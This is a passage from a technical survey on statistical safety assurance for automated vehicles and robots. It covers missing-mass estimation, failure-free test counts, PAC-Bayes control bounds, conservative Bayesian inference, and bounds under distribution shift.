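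Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, uses extreme value theory to choose an ambiguity set. Deo proves that Wasserstein balls exaggerate extreme losses, and do so more when the central distribution has a lighter tail. The proposed set is instead centred on a distribution whose tail is extrapolated from a level where data are still plentiful, and it excludes distributions with heavier tails than this one. As the losses considered become more extreme, the worst-case risk over this set grows at the same rate as the true risk. In tests on Danish fire losses and stock returns, the set was much less conservative than standard ones without understating the risk.

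The guarantee applies to averages of extreme losses, such as the mean of the worst 1%, rather than to failure probabilities, and it holds only in the limit. It also requires the extrapolated tail to have the right shape, so it has the same weakness shown in the table.

### Bounding what nobody has seen

Extrapolation can't estimate the frequency of a new kind of event, such as a mattress falling from a truck, but a log that contains no example still puts an upper bound on its probability. As with failure-free tests, if $n$ independent scenarios contain no example, the event's probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For a log of 10,000 scenarios without a falling mattress, that bound is about three in 10,000.

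The limit applies to one class at a time, and the probabilities of unseen classes can add up. Suppose there are 10,000 rare classes, each with a probability of 10⁻⁵, which together make up 10% of traffic. A log of 10,000 scenarios will contain examples of about 950 of them. Each unseen class has a probability well below the limit of 0.0003, but together they account for 9% of traffic, a total that statisticians call the missing mass.

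Alan Turing found a way to estimate the missing mass while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If $N_1$ classes appear exactly once in a log of $n$ scenarios, the estimate is

$$\hat{M} = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

To see why, suppose we remove one scenario from the log at random. Its class is absent from the remaining scenarios exactly when that class appears only once in the log, which has probability $N_1/n$. The formula is therefore unbiased for the missing mass after $n-1$ scenarios, and nearly so after $n$. In the example, about 905 classes will appear once, which gives the correct 9%. In the simulations of *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), with 100 possible classes, the estimate also followed the true missing mass closely.

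A risk bound needs an upper limit rather than an estimate. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025) compare several intervals in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*. With $N_2$ as the number of classes that appear exactly twice, the usual 95% interval is

$$\frac{N_1}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{N_1+2N_2}}{n}$$

If 40 classes appear once and 15 appear twice among 10,000 scenarios, the estimated missing mass is 0.4%, plus or minus 0.16 percentage points. If no class appears once or twice, the interval shrinks to zero, which is far too optimistic. Chang and colleagues switch to a formula based on the Poisson distribution when the square root is below 2. When no class appears exactly once, the upper end of their interval is $3.7/n$, or $3/n$ for a one-sided 95% limit. These are the same limits as for one unseen class. All these intervals are approximate and assume independent draws from one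 fixed distribution.

To include unseen classes in a risk bound without further assumptions, a team has to count them all as failures and add the missing mass to the risk. In the example, this adds as much as 0.56%, which is 5,600 times a threshold of 10⁻⁶. A car will probably handle most unfamiliar scenarios well, but the log contains no evidence of how many. Reducing the one-sided limit to 10⁻⁶ would take three million scenarios, with no class appearing only once.

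The estimated missing mass also depends on how the team defines the classes. It is 100% if continuous measurements are left ungrouped, because every scenario is then unique, and probably zero if there are only three broad classes.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) show the effect of this choice in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They trained a neural network to sort 9,841 three-second highway scenarios into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They treated completeness as a coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get at least one of every coupon. They added a category with a chosen probability to represent an undiscovered one. The table shows how many scenarios must be logged to include every category with 95% confidence.

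| Known categories | Extra category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

When the extra category is the rarest, the number of scenarios required is close to $3/p$, where $p$ is that category's probability. With 128 or 253 known categories, some are rarer than one in 1,000 and determine this number. A category with a single example among the 9,841 scenarios would by itself require about 29,500 scenarios, close to the figure for 128 categories. By this test, the dataset is therefore large enough only with 64 known categories and an extra category with probability one in 1,000.

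Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and lane keeping were about equally common. The category frequencies therefore differ from those on a real highway, where the required number of scenarios would also be different. The test also allows for only one undiscovered category. If there were 1,000, each with a probability of one in 10,000, finding them all with 95% confidence would take about 99,000 scenarios instead of 30,000.

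De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues (2024) report in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* that it is not uncommon to encounter a new kind of scenario after millions of kilometres. They consider it practically impossible for a single organisation to collect a sufficiently complete set of scenarios for several countries, and propose that companies share them. They also warn that simply merging data from different sources gives inaccurate densities. For example, if some vehicles record continuously and others only when they brake hard, the merged data will contain too much hard braking. Merged data can reveal kinds of scenario that a given fleet has not met, but estimating how often one vehicle will meet them requires correcting for how each source collected its data.

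## Bounds from direct sampling of real use

A team that only needs to estimate the expected risk can run the system on scenarios drawn from real use and count the failures, without estimating the scenario distribution. Rare scenarios, including ones nobody thought of, enter the test as often as they occur in real use, and nobody has to describe them or assign them a probability. The sample also reflects the system's own effect on traffic, such as the sudden cut-ins that a careful car avoids.

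### Tests without a failure

The rule for failure-free tests is the one that gave 2,995 scenarios for a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence. In general, the number $N$ of independent tests needed for a risk bound of $\theta$ with confidence $1-\alpha$ is

$$N = \frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-\theta)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\theta}$$

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives 4,602 failure-free demands for a bound of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. The formula doesn't contain the number of scenario classes or parameters, the number that made the ambiguity sets need so much data.

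*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same rule to cars, counting each mile as a test. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. A fleet of 3,000 would take five months, but a company would presumably decide that its cars were safe enough before putting that many on the road.

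A car that is safer than a human driver can easily fail this test. If its true fatality rate is half the human rate, it has a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a fatality. If its rate is a tenth of the human rate, the chance is 74%.

### Tests with failures

If the system fails $k$ times in $N$ tests, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) limit still gives a bound. It is the failure probability $u$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of only $\alpha$:

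$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}u^i(1-u)^{N-i}=\alpha$$

For rare failures, the 95% limit is a fixed number divided by $N$.

| Fatalities observed | 95% limit | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.5/N | 964 million |
| 12 | 19.4/N | 1.8 billion |

*Available Guardrails* (2026) points out that a team can use the same formula to plan a test, by assuming a true failure rate and calculating how likely the system is to pass. For example, a car with half the human fatality rate would have an 82% chance of passing a test that allows 12 fatalities in 1.8 billion miles.

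The team has to choose the length of the test beforehand. Suppose it plans to stop after 275 million miles if there has been no fatality, and otherwise to continue to 435 million miles and allow one fatality in total. Each row of the table has an error probability of 5%, but a car with exactly the human fatality rate would pass this combined test 7.6% of the time.

Clopper–Pearson limits are slightly too cautious because the number of failures is always a whole number. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), on robots that learn by copying demonstrations, removes this extra caution by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count. After ten runs without a failure, the ordinary 95% limit is 26%, while the randomized limit is typically about 21%. But one time in 20 the random number is so small that the limit is zero, which would be hard to defend in a safety case.

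### When the same scenarios train the system

The binomial bound holds only if the system was finished before the test. After 30 failure-free tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 9.5%. Suppose a team has 50 candidate controllers that each fail in 10% of scenarios, so this bound would be false for all of them. If the team tests only one, it has a 4% chance of seeing no failures and claiming the false bound. But if it runs all 50 on the same 30 scenarios and picks one with a perfect record, that chance rises to 89%, assuming the controllers fail independently.

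If the list of candidates is fixed, the union bound corrects this. The team divides the 5% error probability by the 50 candidates, which adds $\ln 50$ to $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and raises the bound from 9.5% to 20.6%. The team cannot do this division for a neural network, because it is chosen from infinitely many candidates.

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") handles this case. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied it to robots. They assume that $N$ training environments are independent draws from an unknown distribution, where an environment might be a field of obstacles or an object to grasp. Before seeing them, the team chooses a prior $\Pi_0$, a probability distribution over controllers. After training, it has a new distribution $\Pi$, and each time the robot is used, it draws a controller at random from $\Pi$. If harm ranges from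 0 to 1, then with confidence $1-\alpha$

$$R(\Pi) \;\le\; \hat{R}_N(\Pi) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\Pi,\Pi_0)+\ln(2\sqrt{N}/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

Here $\hat{R}_N(\Pi)$ is the average harm in the training environments and $R(\Pi)$ is the expected harm in new ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior.

The inequality holds for every possible $\Pi$ at once, so the team can choose $\Pi$ after seeing the results. In effect, the divergence term replaces the number of candidates. If the prior is uniform over 50 controllers and the team settles on one of them, the divergence is $\ln 50$, the same amount the union bound added. The prior doesn't have to be correct for the bound to hold, but a poor prior makes the bound looser.

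Suppose the chosen controller collides in 8% of 1,000 training environments. At 99% confidence, the second term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3.9+8.8}{2000}} \approx 0.080$$

so the collision risk in new environments is at most 16%. A tighter version of the theorem, which uses the two-bin form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives 13%. Testing the controller on 1,000 fresh environments with the same result would give about 10%, but the team would need twice as many environments.

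### Guarantees for real and simulated robots

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that had to steer among 20 to 40 cylinders. They put a uniform prior on 50 simple steering rules and computed bounds with 99% confidence. They then estimated the true collision rate from 100,000 new environments.

| Training environments | Bound on collision rate | Estimated true rate |
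|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

A neural network controlling a simulated robot arm was trained on 2,000 objects from a public database. The guaranteed success rate was 70.6%, and the arm grasped 82% of 1,000 new objects. When the same network was trained without the divergence term, which limits the distance from the prior, it grasped 78%, so the term also improved performance.

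They also trained a controller for a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This is consistent with the guarantee but barely tests it, because with so few flights we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 72%. The guarantee also applies only to the simulated drone in obstacle fields from the team's own generator. To train a controller, the team has to know how it would perform in every training environment, which usually requires a simulator. PAC-Bayes control removes the need to know the distribution of environments, but system-model error remains.

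Later work mostly improved the prior. *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (Veer and Majumdar, 2020) uses an evolutionary algorithm to find a good prior and then optimizes the bound, with examples on a simulated drone and a simulated four-legged robot. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020) covers grasping mugs, pushing boxes and navigating homes. In both cases, the prior must not depend on the environments used in the bound. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) extends the approach to environments that differ from the training ones.

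These guarantees all bound the risk at several percent. Showing a risk below 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence by reusing the training data takes about 12 million scenarios, even with no training failures and zero divergence, compared with 3 million fresh ones. A divergence of 1,000, which is plausible for a neural network with many parameters, would raise the 12 million to about a billion.

### What the sample has to satisfy

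The binomial and PAC-Bayes bounds omit environment error only because their sampling assumptions exclude it. Bishop and colleagues assume that testers select each of their 4,602 demands with the same probability as in operation and recognize every failure. The bounds also assume that the tests are independent and that the system doesn't change.

Tests that don't match real use multiply the bound by the largest density ratio, as in the example with six tests in one class. Road miles may not be a fair sample of real use either. A company that tests mainly in good weather has mostly sampled good-weather driving, however many miles it records.

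Missed failures have a similar effect. If testers overlook half of all failures, regardless of type, the true bound is twice the calculated one. Crash counts can be this incomplete. For human drivers in the United States, Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and an estimate of 382 when unreported ones are included.

When the human supervisor of a test car takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done. Engineers have to simulate the outcome, including how other drivers would have reacted, so simulator errors again affect the estimate of harm in exactly the most dangerous scenarios.

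The system must stay unchanged, but a company would update its software many times over the 12.5 years in the RAND example. Each update would reset the count of miles to zero unless there were an argument that the old miles still count.

### The worst prior consistent with stated beliefs

Engineers usually have other evidence about a system, such as design reviews or the record of similar products. Bayesian analysis can include this evidence, but when the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on a prior that few experts could justify in every detail.

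In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, the assessor states only a few beliefs that evidence can support. The method then gives the least favourable result across all priors that fit these beliefs.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to the RAND example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose that, before road testing, an assessor has confidence $a$ that a car meets an engineering goal of $g = 1.09\times10^{-10}$ fatalities per mile, a hundredth of the human rate $\theta$. The assessor also rules out rates below $10^{-15}$, because even a perfect driver can have a tyre burst. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the car's rate is below $\theta$.

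For driving without a fatality, the worst prior places probability $a$ exactly at $g$ and the rest just above $\theta$, where an unacceptable car is most likely to pass. Applying Bayes' rule to these two points gives the number of miles needed:

$$n \approx \frac{1}{\theta-g}\,\ln\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-a)}{\alpha\,a}$$

With prior confidence of 90%, this is 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure, and with 10% it is 476 million. The two methods agree when the prior confidence is about one half, although their confidence levels have different meanings. No amount of fatality-free driving can support a claim stricter than $g$, because under the stated beliefs the rate could be exactly $g$.

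The method is very sensitive to failures. After one fatality, supporting a claim of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ fatalities per mile requires 3.9 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, while the exact binomial limit requires 1.15 billion. The worst prior now puts 90% of its probability at the assumed lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵, where a fatality is almost impossible, so one fatality is strong evidence that the car falls in the remaining 10%. The required mileage therefore depends on a lower limit that nobody can measure, and changing it to 10⁻¹⁷ would add another 1.1 billion miles.

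### When tests are correlated

A car may drive well on a thousand clear days and then fail repeatedly in one storm. Failures also cluster when an error corrupts the software's internal state, or when a system receives a run of similar inputs that it handles badly.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two parameters, the failure probability $x$ and the probability $\lambda$ that a failure is followed by another failure. The tests are independent if $\lambda = x$. If $\lambda = 1$, every test has the same outcome as the first. A system with a failure probability just above 10⁻⁴ then passes any number of tests with probability of about 0.9999, so passing them is almost no evidence that it is safe.

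One application of the model is to a nuclear protection system with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁴. The assessor has a full prior for the failure probability and assigns only a 5% chance to positive correlation between tests. As failure-free tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence that the system meets the target at first rises almost as fast as it would if the tests were independent, but then it peaks and falls towards zero.

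A simplified example shows why. Suppose a good system has a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ and a bad one has a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. There is a 60% probability that the system is good and the tests are independent, a 35% probability that it is bad and the tests are independent, and a 5% probability that it is bad and every test repeats the first result.

| Failure-free tests | Probability that the system is good |
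|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 30,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 82% |
| 500,000 | 7% |

The first 30,000 tests without a failure nearly rule out the possibility that the system is bad and the tests are independent. After that, even a good system should have failed at some point, so the better explanation for the lack of failures is that the tests can't reveal them. Salako and Zhao mention two ways this could happen in practice, both of which engineers can investigate: the tests may be too easy, or the procedure for recognizing failures may be faulty.

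The fall to zero depends on the assumption that even a good system sometimes fails. If the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults, that possibility could explain a very long run without failures. Preliminary results by Salako and Zhao suggest that the independent and correlated models then agree much better.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the analysis to tests with failures. In some cases, a few failures gave more confidence in the system than none, because in their model a single failure followed by successes rules out the possibility that every test repeats the first one's result. They also found cases in which assuming independence is conservative, so correlation doesn't always make the standard bound too optimistic.

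### Failure logs without enough detail

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) found that a cautious analysis can also be too optimistic if the log omits the type of failure. Its example is a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow a car's planned manoeuvre or intervene. The monitor can miss a danger or intervene needlessly, but a coarse log records only that it made an error.

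The assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's total error probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and certain that neither type of error has a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. As long as there are no errors, the assessor reaches the same conclusion from either log. Suppose the monitor then makes its first error after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. Restoring the assessor's 95% confidence in the original claim takes about 10¹⁰ further correct decisions with the coarse log and about 10¹³ with the detailed log. If 1,000 cars each make ten decisions per second, that takes about 12 days with the coarse log and 32 years with the detailed log.

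Suppose the error was a missed danger. The stated beliefs allow for a good monitor whose errors are nearly all needless interventions. Such a monitor is extremely unlikely to miss a danger, so the error is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. An assessor with the coarse log can't conclude this, because the error might have been a needless intervention. If the assessor sets a lower limit only on the total error probability, a good monitor might never make one of the two types of error. With the detailed log, the worst-case confidence then drops to zero after one error, and no further testing can restore it.

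The gap is this large partly because 9 × 10¹¹ decisions support a bound less than 1% above the engineering goal. The gap is smaller after fewer decisions. The worst case over all priors is cautious only relative to the data and the model in the analysis. If the types of error are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the worst-case confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest. For two errors, the combinations are two missed dangers, two needless interventions, or one of each. The analysis still assumes that the log's error count is correct.

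### Data needs compared with simulation

Simulation can need much less real data than direct sampling if its assumptions are right. In the lane-change study by Huang and colleagues, 12,304 observations were enough to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event with a standard error of 12%, assuming an exponential tail. Without that assumption, the same precision would take about 69 occurrences of the event, which means about 69 million lane changes.

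When the simulation route avoids such assumptions, it can need more data than direct testing. In the example with five scenario classes, 10,000 logged scenarios and 3,000 simulated tests gave a bound of 2.1 × 10⁻³. Testing the system on 3,000 real scenarios without a failure would have given a tighter bound of 10⁻³. However, direct testing exposes people to an unproven system. The team can collect logs from ordinary cars before the new system exists, and can often reuse them after a software update.

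For some systems, direct sampling isn't possible. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, observing 4,602 real demands would take 4,602 years. The tests at Sizewell B therefore used simulated demands, and their result depends on how well the engineers knew the frequency of each type of incident.

Direct sampling can still check a simulated result. Suppose a simulation gives a car a risk of 10⁻⁷ per scenario, and the car then completes 3 million independent real scenarios without a failure. Its risk is below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence, whatever the errors in the simulator. So the simulated figure is too low by at most a factor of ten, though the real scenarios can't confirm the figure itself.

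## Change between data collection and use

Three million failure-free scenarios from one year put an upper bound on the risk in that year's traffic. They bound the risk in the following year's traffic only if the team can also bound how much the traffic has changed in between, and it can't do that by collecting more data from the first year.

### What more data can't reduce

A theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) keeps the two errors apart. Conformal prediction uses past errors to limit the next one. The user computes an error score for each of $c$ calibration examples and picks a threshold that a share of about $1-\alpha$ of the scores stay below. Suppose a new example comes from a distribution within total variation distance $\rho$ of the old one. With confidence $1-\delta$ in the calibration data, its score stays below the threshold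 with probability at least

$$1-\alpha-\rho-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2c}}$$

The square-root term is estimation error, and $\rho$ is distribution shift. With $\alpha$ at 10%, $\rho$ at 2% and $\delta$ at 5%, the guarantee is 86.6% with 10,000 examples and 87.9% with a million, and it cannot exceed 88% with any number of examples.

### Frequencies, outcomes and reactions

Suppose close cut-ins make up 1% of all cut-ins, and a car crashes in one of every 10,000 close cut-ins but never in other cut-ins. Its crash risk is then 10⁻⁶ per cut-in. Each change in the table triples that risk.

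| Change | Example | What has to be assumed for a bound |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Traffic gets denser, and 3% of cut-ins are close | A cap on how much more common each scenario becomes, with the same crash rate in each |
| Outcomes | The road surface wears smooth, and the car crashes in 3 close cut-ins out of 10,000 | A cap on how much the crash rate rises within a recorded scenario |
| Reactions | Drivers learn that the car always yields, and 3% of the cut-ins it meets are close | A limit on how strongly people react to the system |

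Logs never describe a scenario completely, so two scenarios with the same recorded gap and speed can have different outcomes, one a crash and the other not. If $r(x)$ is the probability of harm given the recorded description $x$, then $R=\int r(x)\,p(x)\,dx$. Denser traffic changes $p$, and a smoother road changes $r$.

A team can detect a change in $p$ by counting scenarios again and correct for it by reweighting the old results, without waiting for crashes. Recounting does not detect a change in $r$, which leaves the counts unchanged. People's reactions to the system may change both $p$ and $r$, but logs from ordinary cars do not include these reactions because nobody has encountered the new car yet.

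### Why some link is necessary

Traffic may stay as it was, or a new kind of vehicle may appear next month that the car hits every time it encounters one. Today's log is equally likely in both futures, so any method computes the same bound from it. That bound is false in the second future unless it is high enough to cover the harm there. A team can rule out the second future only by assuming something about how the new distribution relates to the old one, or by collecting data from the new one.

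*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies this problem for a learner that imitates an expert, such as a human driver, and then works in a changed environment. If the expert visits entirely different states in the two environments, even unlimited demonstrations from the old one can't determine the right action in the new one. The learner therefore gets recordings of the same expert in the new environment without the actions, such as dashcam videos that show the road but not the steering commands. The learner may also stop whenever it is unsure.

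The algorithm keeps every policy that agrees with all the demonstrations. It acts on one of them, uses a few others as checks, and stops as soon as any check would act differently. A few checks are enough because of a symmetry. If the expert and $K$ checks were all drawn at random from the same pool, the expert would be the first to disagree with the chosen policy at most one time in $K+1$. A game-theoretic argument extends this bound to an expert who was not drawn at random.

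The guarantee limits how often the learner stops in the old environment and how much worse than the expert it performs in the new environment before stopping. It doesn't limit how often the learner stops in the new environment, and it doesn't cover any harm after a stop. A car that pulled over every few minutes in snow could satisfy the guarantee, although pulling over on a motorway is dangerous.

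### A PAC-Bayes bound with room for shift

The PAC-Bayes bound for robots assumes that training environments and real ones come from the same distribution. Herceg and Antunes drop this assumption. They start from a version of the bound that puts no cap on the loss:

$$R(\Pi) \;\le\; \hat{R}_N(\Pi) + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\overline{\sigma^2}\,\bigl(\mathrm{KL}(\Pi,\Pi_0)+\ln(N/\alpha)\bigr)}{N-1}}$$

Each controller's loss must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The value of $\sigma$ can differ between controllers, and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average of $\sigma^2$ over the controllers in $\Pi$. If the real distribution lies within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the training distribution, the bound rises by $\overline{L}\rho$, where $\overline{L}$ is the average Lipschitz constant of the loss. This requires the loss to change gradually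 with the disturbance.

For linear systems, both $\sigma$ and $L$ are easy to calculate. The loss is a weighted norm of the vector of all states and control inputs during a run, and $L$ is the largest factor by which the controlled system can magnify a disturbance. If the disturbances are normal with a standard deviation of 0.02 in every component, $\sigma = 0.02\,L$. Training can therefore reduce both added terms by selecting controllers that magnify disturbances less. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for shifted environments added a constant that was the same for every controller.

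Herceg and Antunes tested the bound on a simulated object moving along a line for ten time steps. They set the radius $\rho$ to 0.08 and the confidence to 95%, then shifted the mean of the disturbances within that radius. The average cost exceeded the ordinary bound at every sample size they tried but stayed within the robust bound. The controller trained with the extra term also had a lower cost under the shifted disturbances.

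A radius of 0.08 is large here, since each disturbance consists of 22 numbers and has a typical length of $0.02\sqrt{22}\approx0.094$. The shift term is $0.08\,L$. With 1,000 training runs and a divergence of 10, the sampling term would be only about $0.004\,L$, and more training data would reduce only this term. The experiment confirms that ignoring a shift can invalidate a bound, but it doesn't test whether anyone could have picked a large enough radius without knowing the shift, because the experimenters chose a shift that fit within the radius.

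### Promised and measured coverage

Conformal prediction can make a similar allowance. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed a monitor that predicts, while a system is running, whether it will meet a formal requirement. They calibrate the monitor on its prediction errors in simulated runs and assume that the distribution of real runs lies within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the simulated one. For the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$, the monitor's error margin must cover the errors in a share $1-\delta+\varepsilon$ of the simulated runs, with a small correction for the number of runs.

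In one experiment with a target of 80%, allowing for a shift of $\varepsilon = 0.142$ raised the threshold from the 80th to about the 94th percentile of 2,000 simulated errors. Two variants of the method reached the target over 50 repetitions of 100 test runs each. They also reached it without the allowance for shift, because they were already cautious for other reasons. The experiment therefore supports the guarantee but does not show that these variants needed the extra margin.

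Zhao and colleagues validated the method with a value of $\varepsilon$ estimated from runs of the changed system. They describe $\varepsilon$ as a parameter that users can set to make the monitor more cautious when they don't know the shift. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\delta$, the error threshold becomes infinite and the guarantee is empty. This bound, like others based on total variation, is therefore of little use for rare failures.

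*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) reports what happens as conditions leave the calibrated range. The method lets a robot decline to act when all of its candidate actions look unsafe, and it should keep violations below 5%. The median violation rate was 2.7% without a shift and between 3.8% and 4.4% under three moderate shifts. When one parameter of the setup left its calibrated range, the rate rose gradually:

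| Parameter value | Median violation rate |
|---|---|
| 0.21 | 5.4% |
| 0.22 | 6.3% |
| 0.25 | 8.7% |
| 0.30 | 11.2% |

The suggested remedy is to calibrate on a wider range than the one expected in use. *SAFECAST* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot failure detectors, training and calibrating them on deliberately altered scenes and instructions. Detection improved in simulation and on a real robot arm. However, the method gives no formal guarantee for arbitrary shifts, and detection may still get worse for changes unlike the altered examples.

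### How long traffic stays the same

He and colleagues expect most environment variables to be stationary for long periods, so that $\hat{P}$ needs only infrequent updates. They offer no measurements, but this is plausible for road layouts, lane widths and the laws of friction. Even if most variables are stationary, $\hat{P}$ may still need frequent updates, because a single fast-changing variable can account for most of the risk if the system's failures depend on it.

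The safe interval between updates depends on the margin in the bound and on how quickly dangerous scenarios become more common. A class that becomes 25% more common each year triples in five years. If all failures come from that class and the bound has a threefold margin, updating every five years is just often enough. Seasonal changes allow much less time between updates. In the winter and summer example, the risk differs by half between logs recorded a few months apart.

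Automated vehicles also change the traffic they join. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, report that between 2015 and 2019 the number of companies testing such vehicles on Californian streets rose from 11 to 65, and reported accidents rose from 9 to 104. These counts show that the vehicles on the road can change within four years, but they aren't per mile, so they don't show that driving became more dangerous. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, consider such change certain but add that it may make roads safer.

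### When a new controller changes the data

A safety margin calculated from one controller's data may be wrong for the next controller, even if nobody else reacts to the change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every calibration run is safe but the resulting controller is not.

An object must stay at positions $x\ge0$. In the team's model, a positive input moves the object up, but in reality it moves the object down, at a speed of $(1+x)$ times the input. During calibration the input is always negative, so the object moves up and never gets near the edge. The team measures the model's error in these runs and gives the new controller a safety margin of that size. Near the edge, the new controller applies a positive input to move the object away, but this moves the object down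 and out of the safe region. A larger margin makes the controller push harder in that direction.

Suppose the calibration input is −0.1, each run lasts one unit of time, and starting positions are uniform between 0 and 1. Conformal prediction gives an error limit of 0.31 for 90% of runs. If the controller lets the object approach the edge at a rate of at most 0.1 times its distance from the edge per unit of time, about 34% of the new runs leave the safe region, compared with the promised maximum of 10%.

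To repair the guarantee, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues limit how much the error can grow when the controller changes, and add that amount to the margin. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) does the same for a self-driving vehicle among pedestrians who react to it. In simplified form, let $r$ be the current allowance for errors in predicting where pedestrians will walk, and $\hat{r}$ the allowance that the latest data call for. If each extra metre of allowance changes the errors by at most $b$ metres, the new allowance $r'$ must satisfy

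$$r' = \hat{r} + b\,(r'-r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r'=\frac{\hat{r}-b\,r}{1-b}$$

when $\hat{r}$ is larger than $r$ and $b$ is below 1. If the car now allows 1 metre and the data call for 1.2, then $b=0.5$ gives 1.4 metres and $b=0.9$ gives 3 metres. If $b$ is 1 or more, this argument supports no finite allowance. After driving with the new allowance, the team measures again, and both papers give conditions under which repeated updates settle down.

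The bound depends heavily on $b$, which the team can't estimate from data recorded under only one policy because people may react differently to another. The team has to assume a value for $b$ or try several policies in conditions where mistakes are harmless.

### Reactive people as limited adversaries

The distribution of people's reactions may be too uncertain to estimate at all. He and colleagues propose separating variables that are almost independent of the system, such as the weather, from those that the system strongly affects. The second group gets no distribution. The team assumes the worst behaviour within limits set by laws, regulations and knowledge of the field. If $z$ stands for the independent variables, $a$ for people's behaviour and $A$ for the behaviour within the limits, then

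$$R \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\Bigl[\max_{a\in A} f(z,a)\Bigr] + P(a\notin A)$$

The bound still holds if people learn, adapt or try to cause a crash, as long as their behavior stays within $A$. The last term covers behavior outside $A$, such as running a red light, and the team must still estimate how often it occurs.

The limits also determine how pessimistic the bound is. Suppose a car follows another at 20 metres per second, reacts after half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the leader brakes no harder than that, a gap of 10 metres is enough to avoid a crash. Allowing the leader to brake at 9 metres per second squared raises the required gap to about 16 metres. If the car spends 3% of its scenarios at gaps between 10 and 16 metres, the bound with the higher limit counts all of those scenarios as crashes, however rarely anyone brakes that hard.

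He and colleagues put the behaviour of surrounding drivers in the group that needs no adversary, because ordinary driving data can supply a model of it. That choice seems doubtful for an unusually cautious car, because if drivers learn that it always yields, they no longer behave towards it as they do in the ordinary data.

### Monitoring the operational profile

Haensel and colleagues describe a loop that keeps a risk estimate up to date after release:

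1. Every vehicle counts how often it meets each scenario class, and the manufacturer adds the counts to those it already has.
2. The manufacturer recalculates the class frequencies and the risk.
3. If the risk exceeds the limit, it works out the smallest number of extra tests that would bring it back down, and assigns them to classes that have become more common.
4. It runs the tests and returns to the first step.

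The estimated risk is $\sum_i p_i/(t_i+2)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$ and $t_i$ is the number of failure-free tests in that class. This is an expected value based on a uniform prior for each class's failure probability, not a confidence bound. The plan that needs the fewest tests for a given estimated risk makes $t_i+2$ proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$, so a class four times as common gets about twice as many tests.

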